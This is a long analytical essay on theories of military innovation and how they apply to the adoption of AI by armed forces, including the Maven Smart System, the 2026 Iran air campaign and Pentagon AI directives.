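Posen argues that militaries prefer familiar doctrine because officers have spent their careers mastering it, and a new one would make much of their knowledge worthless. Ministers leave the generals alone in calm years, but when a foreign threat grows, ministers worry about losing a war, examine the generals' plans and demand changes. Ministers rarely know enough to design a doctrine, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with outsiders.

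If Posen is right, major changes should follow a rise in threat, and the pressure should come from civilians. A service that transformed itself when the threat was low, without civilian pressure, would count against the theory. Posen tested it on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. British air defence fits well. Neville Chamberlain's government pressed for fighters, and Sir Hugh Dowding was ready to use them.

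Many officers also like the idea of the maverick. Drake and McClain (2024), two American lieutenant colonels, quote General James Mattis's advice to protect "the mavericks in your service", who wear rumpled uniforms and upset the bureaucracy. Mattis was addressing senior officers, who are the main actors in Stephen Rosen's rival theory in *Winning the Next War*.

Rosen thinks civilians have limited power to change a military because officers decide whom to promote. In his account, respected senior officers persuade their colleagues of a new theory of victory, then create a promotion path so that young officers who specialise in the new way of fighting can reach high rank. Those officers continue the change after its sponsors retire. In the US Navy, for example, a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for trained aviators, so an ambitious young officer could take up flying and still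 hope to command a major ship.

This process takes as long as a junior officer needs to become a senior one. Rosen's theory predicts that a reform without a promotion path will fade when its sponsor leaves. The theory would be doubtful if many lasting changes had come quickly, or from outsiders whom senior officers opposed.

Dowding was a senior officer, so British air defence also fits Rosen's theory and can't show which of the two theories is right. A better test would be a case where a threat rose suddenly and ministers wanted change, but no senior officer did.

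### What officers can imagine

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains military doctrine by the beliefs that officers share. In 1928, French politicians cut conscripts' service to one year. The left had long distrusted professional soldiers because it feared a right-wing government might use them against it. French officers believed that men who served so briefly could only hold prepared positions, so they settled on a defensive doctrine. Kier argues that the law did not force this choice, because an army with different beliefs about conscripts could have trained the same men to attack.

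Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how three countries thought about precision weapons, sensors and computers. By the early 1980s, Soviet officers were writing that these technologies would transform war, although their country was behind in making them. The United States had built many of the weapons but did not take up the theory until around the end of the Cold War. Israel had used such weapons in battle but was the last of the three to develop a theory. Adamsky attributes this order to culture, arguing that Soviet officers valued grand theory and Israeli officers valued practical improvisation.

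On this view, two armies with the same weapon and a similar enemy will use it differently if their officers hold different beliefs. If armies with very different cultures kept arriving at the same doctrine, the theory would be wrong. Griffin describes work by Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, who found that senior leaders can reshape a military's culture, outside shocks can disrupt it, and a military can copy professional habits from another country.

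Cultural explanations are too easy to construct afterwards. A historian who already knows that France stayed on the defensive will easily find defensive beliefs in French staff papers. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to describe the officers' beliefs before the weapon arrived and say which uses the officers would overlook.

### Adoption capacity

Posen and Rosen mainly explain who pushes for a change. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) examines which states can carry one out, and argues that adopting an innovation requires both money and reorganisation.

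Horowitz uses the term "financial intensity" for the money a state has to mobilise to adopt an innovation. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, it depends mainly on the price of each unit. It is lower for technology that also has civilian uses.

Organisational capital is a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz describes it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets" and measures it for states in three ways:

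- **Critical task focus** is how broadly a military defines its job, which Horowitz judges from its internal documents. A force that confuses its methods with its goals finds change harder. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, which was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it struggled to adopt counterinsurgency methods.
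- **Experimentation** is how much a military spends on trying out new ideas, according to its budget.
- **Organisational age** is the number of years since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war. Horowitz expects older organisations to have more people who can block a change, and more who have built their careers on the old methods.

Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires from the amount held by the first state to use it successfully. Other states start to respond at what he calls the demonstration point, when that first user shows what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can try to adopt the innovation, try to counter it, join an alliance or stay neutral.

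A state adopts an innovation successfully only if it has enough money and organisational capital. The more an innovation requires of either, the fewer states will try to adopt it and the more slowly it will spread. High costs favour countries that are already rich and powerful. The need to reorganise gives the first user a longer lead, and it can also hinder rich states with rigid bureaucracies and help smaller, more flexible rivals.

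| | Little reorganisation | Major reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of poor ones. Example: nuclear weapons | Very few adopt it, and the first user keeps a long lead. Example: aircraft carriers |
| **Low cost** | It spreads quickly, and nobody keeps a lead for long. | Newer, more flexible organisations adopt it, while established ones struggle. Example: suicide bombing |

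Horowitz's fourth case, the battleship, was moderately expensive and moderately hard to absorb. None of his main cases is both cheap and easy to absorb, so his prediction for that combination is the least tested.

### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

Carriers, their aircraft and their escort ships are expensive. A navy also has to train pilots and deck crews, plan attacks far beyond the range of its guns, and give aviators authority that gunnery officers used to hold. Horowitz therefore expects that few states will master carrier warfare and that the leader will stay ahead for a long time.

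The record since 1945 largely supports this. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, notes that he separates the spread of carriers from the spread of carrier warfare. Some navies acquired the ships without learning to fight with them as the Americans did. Most countries invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier, or relied on an alliance with the United States.

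But how accurate the prediction is depends on how strictly Horowitz defines adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that he seems to require a very large carrier with a full group of escorts, which leaves the United States as the only successful adopter. France's *Charles de Gaulle* is smaller, but it also launches aircraft by catapult. The review suggests treating adoption as a matter of degree, which would make France an almost successful adopter. It also points out that carriers changed so much over the decades that it is hard to pick a single demonstration point.

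*Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020) raises a deeper objection, about Britain's record between the wars. It argues that the Royal Navy used its carriers differently from the Americans because it had different problems. Britain had bases in the regions where it expected to fight, and its ships would face land-based enemy aircraft in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East. The article calls British carrier warfare a creative solution that worked for the first couple of years of the war. In November 1940, for example, 21 biplanes from one British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto.

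The Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton* argues that the carrier was decisive only in the war against Japan, where it matured in less than four years. A scholar who treats American practice in the Pacific as the correct way to use carriers will therefore count some sensible British choices as mistakes. Britain may still have done worse than it could have, but its lag in adopting carriers looks shorter if it was never trying to build an American-style fleet.

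Nuclear weapons are the best contrast. They are extremely expensive to develop, but even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power without requiring it to retrain its whole military. Horowitz argues that cost has been an important reason so few states have them, and he expects it to fall as knowledge spreads, allowing more states to acquire them. A country can also build up a nuclear programme gradually over many years, whereas an aircraft carrier is of no use to a navy until it is finished.

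But cost does not fully explain who has the bomb. The Yale Review of International Studies points to North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, which wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. South Korea was richer but gave up its programme after the United States promised to protect it with American nuclear weapons. Horowitz accepts that threats and alliances influence what states want, and says many capable countries chose American protection. His theory is therefore better at explaining who can adopt an innovation than who will.

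The battleship case shows how a latecomer can benefit. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had the most to lose because it owned the largest fleet of older ships. Germany started behind, but it had fewer ships to replace and narrowed the gap.

### The dispute over suicide bombing

Horowitz had few innovations by states to study, so he also tested his theory on terrorist groups. He told CNAS (2010), a Washington think tank, that these groups also face budget pressures, and that members whose prestige depends on the old methods can block a change. Suicide bombing is cheap (a common estimate is $150 for the bomb), but it forces an established group to change how it recruits and trains. Horowitz therefore predicted that younger groups would be more likely to adopt it.

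He studied 233 groups that had each carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. For religious groups, he estimated a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting suicide bombing in their first five years, falling to 27 per cent by year fifteen and 15 per cent by year twenty-two. For other groups, the chance never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. Links between groups also mattered. In the 1990s, al-Qaeda sent people to learn from Hezbollah despite their religious differences. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns* also found that suicide bombing spread between groups in the same social network from 1981 to 2000.

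In 2014 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli re-examined this test in *The spread of military innovations*. They argued that Horowitz had not really measured age, because he subtracted each group's founding year from 2006 even if the group had long since disappeared. A group active only in 1983 would get an age of 23, and one active only in 2005 would get an age of 1, though each had lasted a single year. The measure therefore reflects when a group was founded, not how bureaucratic it had become. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the method was already famous, and some of these may have formed intending to use it.

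The Gillis also objected that Horowitz assumed every group was equally interested in suicide bombing, and so treated groups that didn't want to use it the same as groups that couldn't. They proposed that groups adopt it when their enemy is hard to attack in other ways, which they measured roughly by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. When the Gillis included this measure, Horowitz's age measure was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

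Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) quoted and answered his main points in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. He said founding dates were the right measure because his main prediction was that groups founded before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s would be less likely to adopt it. He ran new tests that accounted for when groups had stopped operating. He also doubted that tanks had much to do with attacks on police stations or buses, and noted that the Gillis' data on armies ended in 2001.

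The Gillis conceded that their measure was imperfect, but pointed out that about three-quarters of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which are usually well protected. They also said that the new tests still could not separate a group's flexibility from when it was founded. The second argument seems stronger, because a group founded in 1975 and one founded in 2003 differed in much more than their bureaucracy.

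The dispute weakens Horowitz's largest statistical test more than the theory as a whole. The Gillis themselves believe that organisational problems slow the spread of military innovations in general, and found that they did so for drone warfare. But without the suicide-bombing test, the theory depends mainly on a few naval and nuclear cases, where it is hard to rule out other explanations.

### Who fights well with the same weapon

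Adopting an innovation does not guarantee success in battle. Armies with similar equipment perform very differently, and E-International Relations summarises research on why. Stephen Biddle argues that armies do better on modern battlefields if they share information openly, promote on merit, train realistically and let junior leaders make decisions. These habits help soldiers spread out, use cover and still act together. The Prussian infantry used similar methods in 1866.

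Caitlin Talmadge explains why some rulers do not want such an army. A dictator who fears a coup more than a foreign invasion has good reason to promote loyal officers over able ones, limit training and stop commanders from acting on their own. These precautions protect the ruler, but they leave the army bad at fighting conventional wars. If Talmadge is right, the same army should improve when its ruler relaxes these precautions. Iraq's army improved in the later years of the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein gave his generals more freedom.

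A dictatorship may have the money for a new weapon and an army young enough to reorganise, but its ruler may forbid the training that would make the weapon useful. Talmadge's theory covers this case, which Horowitz's can miss.

### Testing the theories on four weapons

Posen, Rosen, Horowitz and the cultural theorists all claim that their theories apply broadly, so the theories should help with weapons these writers did not choose. The verdicts below are judgements, because Horowitz did not score these weapons and the evidence on officers' beliefs is uneven.

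| Case | Posen: threat and civilian pressure | Rosen: senior sponsors and promotion | Kier and Adamsky: culture | Horowitz: money and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle gun, Austria and Prussia | **Fails.** After its defeat in 1859, Austria's army copied French tactics | **Partly fits.** Moltke had a theory of victory, but so did Benedek | **Fits.** Austrian officers thought nervous conscripts needed dense columns | **Partly fits.** Breech-loaders required better training, but organisational age favours Austria |
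| Machine gun before 1914 | **Partly fits.** Armies used it in familiar ways, but civilian support achieved little | **Fits.** Specialists had no corps of their own, and doctrine developed slowly | **Partly fits.** It explains faith in the bayonet, but not why armies bought similar numbers | **Fits** the wide spread of the gun. **No prediction** about how to group the guns |
| Aeroplane before 1914 | **Partly fits.** Fear of France spurred Germany, but generals led the change | **Partly fits.** It had senior sponsors, but spread too fast for promotions to matter | **No clear prediction** | **Fits** the rapid spread. **No prediction** about why France lost its lead |
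| British tanks, 1919–42 | **Fails.** The army built tank brigades while ministers gave priority to air defence | **Fits** the creation of a tank force. **No prediction** about how well it would fight | **Hard to test** without evidence of earlier beliefs | **Fits.** Germany had lost a war and its old regime, and Britain had not |

Horowitz's measure of organisational age gives opposite results for the needle gun and the tank. Germany had lost a war in 1918 and changed its regime twice by 1939. Britain had won that war and kept its institutions, so the measure correctly suggests that Germany would find it easier to reorganise around the tank than Britain would.

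If flexibility is measured by the time since a country's last defeat or revolution, Austria was more flexible than Prussia in 1866. Austria had lost a war to France seven years earlier, while Prussia had not lost a major war since Napoleon's time and had last had a revolution in 1848. Austria was flexible in the sense that it soon rewrote its drill regulations after its defeat, but it chose the wrong tactics. A recent defeat may make an army more willing to change without making it better at choosing what to change.

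The American machine gun is a test of Posen's theory. Captain Parker was a maverick with the president as a civilian ally, yet Congress refused the money. Posen could reply that the United States faced no serious threat in 1908, so most civilians saw no need to act. Rosen's theory also fits the failure, since Parker had annoyed the senior officers whose support he needed.

Rosen's theory is weakest at explaining how quickly armies adapt. The French army went from first ordering aeroplanes to dividing its squadrons sensibly in about five years, which was too short for any pilot to rise from lieutenant to general. Promotions may matter less when a weapon adds something new, such as aerial reconnaissance, than when it threatens an established branch.

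The table also shows that the theories of Posen, Rosen and Horowitz are better at explaining whether an army would acquire a new weapon than whether it would choose a good way to use it. The cultural theory addresses that choice, but applying it requires the most information about what officers believed beforehand.

### A field built on successes

In 2006 the analyst Adam Grissom surveyed research on military innovation and found that scholars implicitly counted only successful changes as innovations. They studied reforms that made a military more effective, and "few would consider studying counterproductive policies as innovations". Kuo (2021) quotes this finding in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* and could name only two published political science studies that theorised about how innovation can do harm. Both, by Chris Demchak and Jon Lindsay, examined how complicated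 technology can make a military less effective.

This is a serious problem for using the theories to make predictions. Suppose a scholar studies ten successful reforms and finds that nine had a powerful sponsor. If nine out of ten harmful reforms also had one, knowing that a new reform has a powerful sponsor doesn't help predict whether it will work.

The interwar RAF is a real example of this problem. Under Trenchard it had a senior sponsor, a theory of victory and good careers for officers who believed in bombing, so it met Rosen's conditions for lasting change. The theory correctly predicts that the RAF would commit itself to bombing, but not whether bombing would work, which a minister in 1935 also needed to know.

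Grissom's criticism applies less to Horowitz's work on terrorist groups, because 192 of the 233 groups he studied never adopted suicide bombing. He could compare adopters with non-adopters, which is impossible when studying only successes. Another exception is Andrew Bacevich's history of the US Army's unsuccessful pentomic division, to which Griffin largely traces the study of rivalry between services.

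Grissom also found that researchers had mostly studied change ordered from the top. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls Rosen's account "bottom-up" because it involves competition within a service, but senior officers still play the decisive part in it. Soldiers in the field often make changes without them. German troops in the Spanish Civil War found that their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun worked very well against tanks. A German army review in 1937 rejected it for that job, but in the Second World War it became one of Germany's most feared anti-tank weapons.

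Griffin describes a surge of research on such changes after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when Western militaries gave scholars unusual access. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, still finds that the US military directs most of its innovation effort at the level of whole services and above. Good ideas from the field do not always reach the rest of the force. Nina Kollars found that American soldiers who armed and armoured ordinary trucks solved their immediate problem through informal networks, but did not necessarily produce permanent change. Sergio Catignani found that British army units in Afghanistan that adapted well on their own can even make the army as a whole less likely to learn, because their success makes the need seem less urgent.

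## Does the history of weapons carry over to AI?

The needle gun, the machine gun and the early aeroplane each had only a few uses. AI software can find a vehicle in a drone's video, predict when an engine will fail or draft an order, so these weapons may be a poor comparison. Several political scientists compare AI with electricity instead, but they disagree about what that comparison implies for the first military to adopt AI.

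### More like an engine than a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz called AI an "enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Armies put engines in lorries, tanks and aircraft, though an engine is not itself a weapon. Horowitz saw three broad military uses for AI: directing machines such as drones, interpreting information such as video, and helping commanders coordinate a battle.

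He then used adoption-capacity theory, his account of how cost and reorganisation affect the spread of innovations, to ask how long the first user would stay ahead. The answer depends largely on who develops the technology. Private firms sell to many customers, and competitors copy whatever makes money. If armed forces can use much the same algorithms as shops and banks, AI should spread quickly and the first user should gain little. In the nineteenth century, railways let armies move much faster, but companies were building them everywhere to carry goods, so no country could keep an advantage in railways for long. By contrast, stealth technology has only military uses, and other countries have found it very hard to copy.

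Some military AI might be more like stealth. Horowitz's example was software for managing a battle at machine speed, which had no obvious civilian counterpart. A state that developed it in secret could keep a long lead, and so could rich states if nobody else could afford the computing power. In 2018, Horowitz did not predict which path military AI would take. In his later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects most military uses to draw on commercial algorithms and the first user to gain limited advantages.

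The American experience since then matches neither future exactly. The US military's main targeting software, Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the forces available to strike it and order the strike. This is close to the battle management that Horowitz thought might be exclusively military. Yet a private company, Palantir, built the platform, and another, Anthropic, supplied its language models. A rival could buy similar software but not the data that Maven uses. In 2024 the version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.

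### What happened with electricity

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) examines the comparison between AI and electricity in detail. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means it has many uses but brings large benefits only after much else has changed around it. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout to suit.

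Ding and Dafoe call the military version of this process a "general-purpose military transformation". They expect it to be broad, because many branches find many uses for the technology, and to take decades. They also expect it to strengthen armed forces indirectly, by making industry more productive.

History supports Kathleen Hicks's point that electricity's most obvious military use was not its most valuable one. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores, but armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and a way to fire a ship's guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever" (quoted in Ding and Dafoe's earlier draft, *Engines of Power*, 2021). That same year, the Russians jammed Japanese ships' radio signals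 in the first known use of electronic warfare.

The delays varied widely by service. The British fleet had radio in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but the first air force in Ding and Dafoe's table to have a full set of radio equipment was Germany's, in 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it. Senior officers disliked a device that let people on land give orders to a captain at sea.

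Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who benefits. They argue that an army that wants to electrify needs electricians, spare parts and a civilian industry to supply them, not just a dynamo. On this view, a general-purpose technology such as electricity can help strong militaries stay ahead, provided their countries also have strong civilian industries in it.

Russia is their main evidence. It had pioneered radio jamming, and its naval mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read Russian marching orders.

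Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia was simply bad at new technology by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few other uses. Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea during the war.

The check is clever but not conclusive, because the navy ran the submarines while the army lost at Tannenberg, and the two services may have differed in competence as well as technology. Russia's submarines also suffered because they depended on German engines, which suggests a weak industrial base can hold back a narrow technology too.

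So far, the evidence on AI gives some support to both sides. Chatham House (2026) thinks that heavy investment in AI with both civilian and military uses may help smaller powers catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but under 10 per cent do in many poorer countries. If militaries depend on civilian skills, small rich states may well close the gap with the great powers while poor ones fall further behind.

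### How long the lags were

The table follows one country for each technology. For AI, it separates the image recognition of Project Maven from general language models.

| | Needle gun (Prussia) | Maxim gun (Britain) | Aeroplane (France) | Project Maven (US) | Language models (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising version appears | 1836 | 1883 | 1908 | 2012 | 2022 |
| Military orders it | 1840 | 1887 | 1909 | April 2017 | 2024–25 |
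| Units first receive it | 1848 | 1890 | 1910 | December 2017 | 2024–25 |
| Notable use in war | 1864, Denmark | 1898, Sudan | 1914, France | 2017, against ISIS | 2026, Iran |
| Suitable doctrine and organisation | 1866 | 1915 | 1914 | No date yet | No date yet |
| **Years from promising version** | 30 | 32 | 6 | 14 so far | 4 so far |
| **Years from order** | 26 | 28 | 5 | 9 so far | 1–2 so far |

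The dates when each army had suitable doctrine are matters of judgement. By a stricter standard, the Prussian and British dates would be later, because both armies still had much to improve.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates the AI breakthrough to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared. It gives 2019 for the first usable product, the language model GPT-2, and November 2022 for the first mass standard, ChatGPT. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, and Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analysts received its first algorithms that December. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring the model Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in July 2025.

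Neither AI column has a date for suitable doctrine because the work is unfinished. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the US government's audit office on the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, commanders and weapons. Maven is now central to that plan. The auditors found no framework to guide the plan and little awareness of the lessons from earlier experiments.

Whether the United States has been slower with AI than France was with the aeroplane depends on the start date. Counting from 2012, it has already taken more than twice France's six years, but counting from the release of ChatGPT, it is still within six years. Both counts are defensible, because the software changed so much. In 2017 Maven's algorithms helped analysts count cars and people in drone video. By 2026 the system could propose ways to attack a target, and officers had to learn when to trust its proposals.

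Predictions are just as sensitive to the choice of precedent and starting date. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timeline, the long wait could last until around the 2050s. That is about forty years after the early 2010s, which matches the time American factories took to electrify. But Ding and Dafoe say *military* electrification was complete only in the Second World War, more than seventy years after the dynamo, which they date to 1866 (or 1871 in the draft). An equal wait for AI would last until the 2080s. The British navy took 26 years to go from the discovery of radio waves to a working network, which would give a date of 2038 for AI, counting from 2012. The French aeroplane's six years, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would give 2028.

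### Where AI differs from a rifle

Software is easy to copy, while rifles have to be made one by one. The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the US Marine Corps made it available to every command in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By contrast, some British battalions still had no Maxim guns seven years after the army began issuing them.

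Software is easy to copy, which shortens the wait between buying it and issuing it. But easy copying may lengthen the wait for doctrine, because a supplier can change a model within weeks, while officers may still be learning the old version. It also hides the lag, because having a user account is little evidence that someone uses the software well. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that his department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting them to the supplies needed for a long war.

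AI failures are hard to see in advance. A machine gun crew knew at once when the gun jammed, but image-recognition software can give wrong answers with high confidence, as the experimental missile-spotting program did. Allen warned in 2017 that enemies could also fool such software by changing an image in ways people cannot see. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) writes that language models produce false statements that sound very confident. Plummer wants independent testers to try to break every system before anyone uses it to choose or attack targets.

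Testing this thoroughly should lengthen the lag, but the extra time would be worthwhile. Without such testing, militaries may wrongly think they have finished adopting AI. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. That figure measures speed, not how often the software or its users were wrong. Similarly, British bomber crews' reports did not establish where their bombs had landed, and Butt had to check the photographs to find out.

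The same language model can also answer questions about a battlefield and summarise a policy document. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven, which combines several models, now helps with logistics, readiness and budgeting. This versatility should shorten the lag for office work, where civilian habits carry over easily. Targeting and planning should take longer because they need their own doctrine and training. An average across all these uses would hide the slow ones, much as an average for military radio would have hidden the air forces. One undiscovered fault in a shared model could also affect many tasks at once.

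Suppliers have more say over military AI than they had over most earlier weapons. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using other models in classified systems.

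Commercial suppliers shorten the lag at first, because the military doesn't have to invent the technology. They can lengthen it later if a dispute forces users to start again with another model. Militaries also depended on private industry before AI. Prussia got its needle guns slowly because Dreyse had only one factory. The US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian power companies had.

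### What a handful of cases can show

One objection to all these comparisons is that "military AI" covers too many different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that people should judge particular systems for this reason. A program that predicts engine failures and one that recommends targets have different users and fail in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same adoption lag.

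Another objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption. A language model can write software, answer a new user's questions and help draft training material, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes whether this will happen as a central dispute among forecasters. If AI can remove the obstacles to its own use, past delays may be a poor guide to how long its adoption will take.

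Horowitz's article was about narrow systems that each do one task. He set aside artificial general intelligence, which might give the first country to develop it a lasting lead. The leading language models of 2026 are already much more general than those narrow systems. Even so, he still compares AI to electricity. In *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* (The New York Times, 2026), he said that nobody talks about "an electricity arms race".

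Faster software would not remove every delay. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) finds that making a new technology work for a military is often harder than developing it, because old systems, purchasing rules and habits get in the way. A model could write a new manual in an afternoon, but officers would still have to agree on it and troops would have to practise it. Rapid civilian adoption is also weak evidence about war because, as Plummer points out, businesses have plentiful data and no enemy trying to deceive their software.

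A few historical cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The case of the French aeroplane shows that a military does not always need decades to use a new technology well, and the case of the British machine gun shows that buying a weapon early does not guarantee good doctrine. Cases can also show how a delay happens, as when American naval officers resisted radio because it threatened their authority.

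The historical cases are a much worse guide to how long a delay will last. The three lags in the table, counted from the first order, are 26, 28 and 5 years. Their average is about 20 years, which is not close to any of them. Even if AI's lag came from the same pool, there would be a one-in-two chance that it was shorter than 5 years or longer than 28, because it would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in length. With five past cases, the chance of falling outside their range would still be one in three. The real uncertainty is greater, since historians chose these cases because they are famous, and the European armies in them copied one another.

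A better test would compare different uses of AI within one military. Horowitz argued that Project Maven was easy to accept because analysing drone video did not threaten any high-status job. Swarms of cheap drones would be much harder for an air force run by fighter pilots to accept. If the need to reorganise causes the delay, the United States would be expected to adopt image analysis quickly and drone swarms slowly, even when both work. Adopting both equally fast would count against the theory, no matter how long armies took to accept the machine gun.

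## How are armed forces fielding AI now?

Armed forces announce far more AI than they use, and an order to adopt a system does not prove that any unit has it. In early 2026 the United States used AI software to find and rank targets for a large air campaign against Iran, but that December its new command for drone warfare still consisted of a plan, a small staff and a list of deadlines.

The evidence is also very uneven across countries. American officials, auditors and reporters publish a lot, and Ukrainian soldiers talk to foreign researchers, but Russia, China and Israel reveal much less.

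### Targeting in the Iran campaign

US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, ran its targeting through the Maven Smart System, which by then included Anthropic's Claude. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* by Jake Steckler (2026), a researcher and former US Army aviation officer. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the same number for strikes, which could exceed the number of targets because aircraft may hit one target several times.

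According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before they had image-recognition software, 1,000 a day with it, and 5,000 a day once Claude had streamlined their work.

American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is about 7 per cent of the 5,000 a day that the official said the staff could prepare. Something other than the software must have limited the rate of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs, the number of targets worth hitting or the time commanders took to approve them.

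The official's figures also don't show that AI made each person fifty times more productive. They leave out how many people worked on targets at each stage, how long they spent on each one and what counted as processing it. A team can get through more targets by working faster, adding staff or checking less.

None of these numbers measures accuracy. A count of targets would include the air strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 175 children and teachers and was under formal investigation by August. Steckler does not link that strike to AI.

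The numbers also don't measure progress in the war. Steckler thinks the bombing produced few good strategic results, and compares the target counts with the tallies of sorties and bombs that misled Americans in Vietnam. In his view, Maven has made air strikes faster and more numerous without changing how the United States fights.

### Orders to move faster

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) in a six-page memorandum on 9 January. (President Trump gave the Defense Department that name in 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress.) Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, and gave several orders to bring it about:

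- **New models.** The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- **Barrier Removal Board.** A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- **Contracts.** Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must let the department put the product to "any lawful use".
- **Exercises.** Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems.

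Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and rules against sharing data. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what its users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said, "we are blowing up these barriers".

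The board can drop tests that only the department's own rules require, but it can't waive the American law that requires the armed forces to test weapons and equipment in the field under realistic combat conditions. The 30-day deadline leaves little time for testing unless a supplier hands over its model before the public release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing could defeat the purpose, because troops will learn to avoid a model whose failures nobody has identified.

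Hegseth's orders have had mixed results. He named seven projects to set the pace and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by mid-August the department had missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. But one of the seven, GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, had already spread widely. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites a count by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, of 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Michael gave the example of a yearly report to Congress that would take five hours instead of 200, which is a useful saving but doesn't require the military to fight differently.

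Trump added a broader order on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial products where they can, make sure systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for lawful use.

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The existing version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler calls loose by design, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum also requires a yearly review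 of the directive, so the rules may keep changing.

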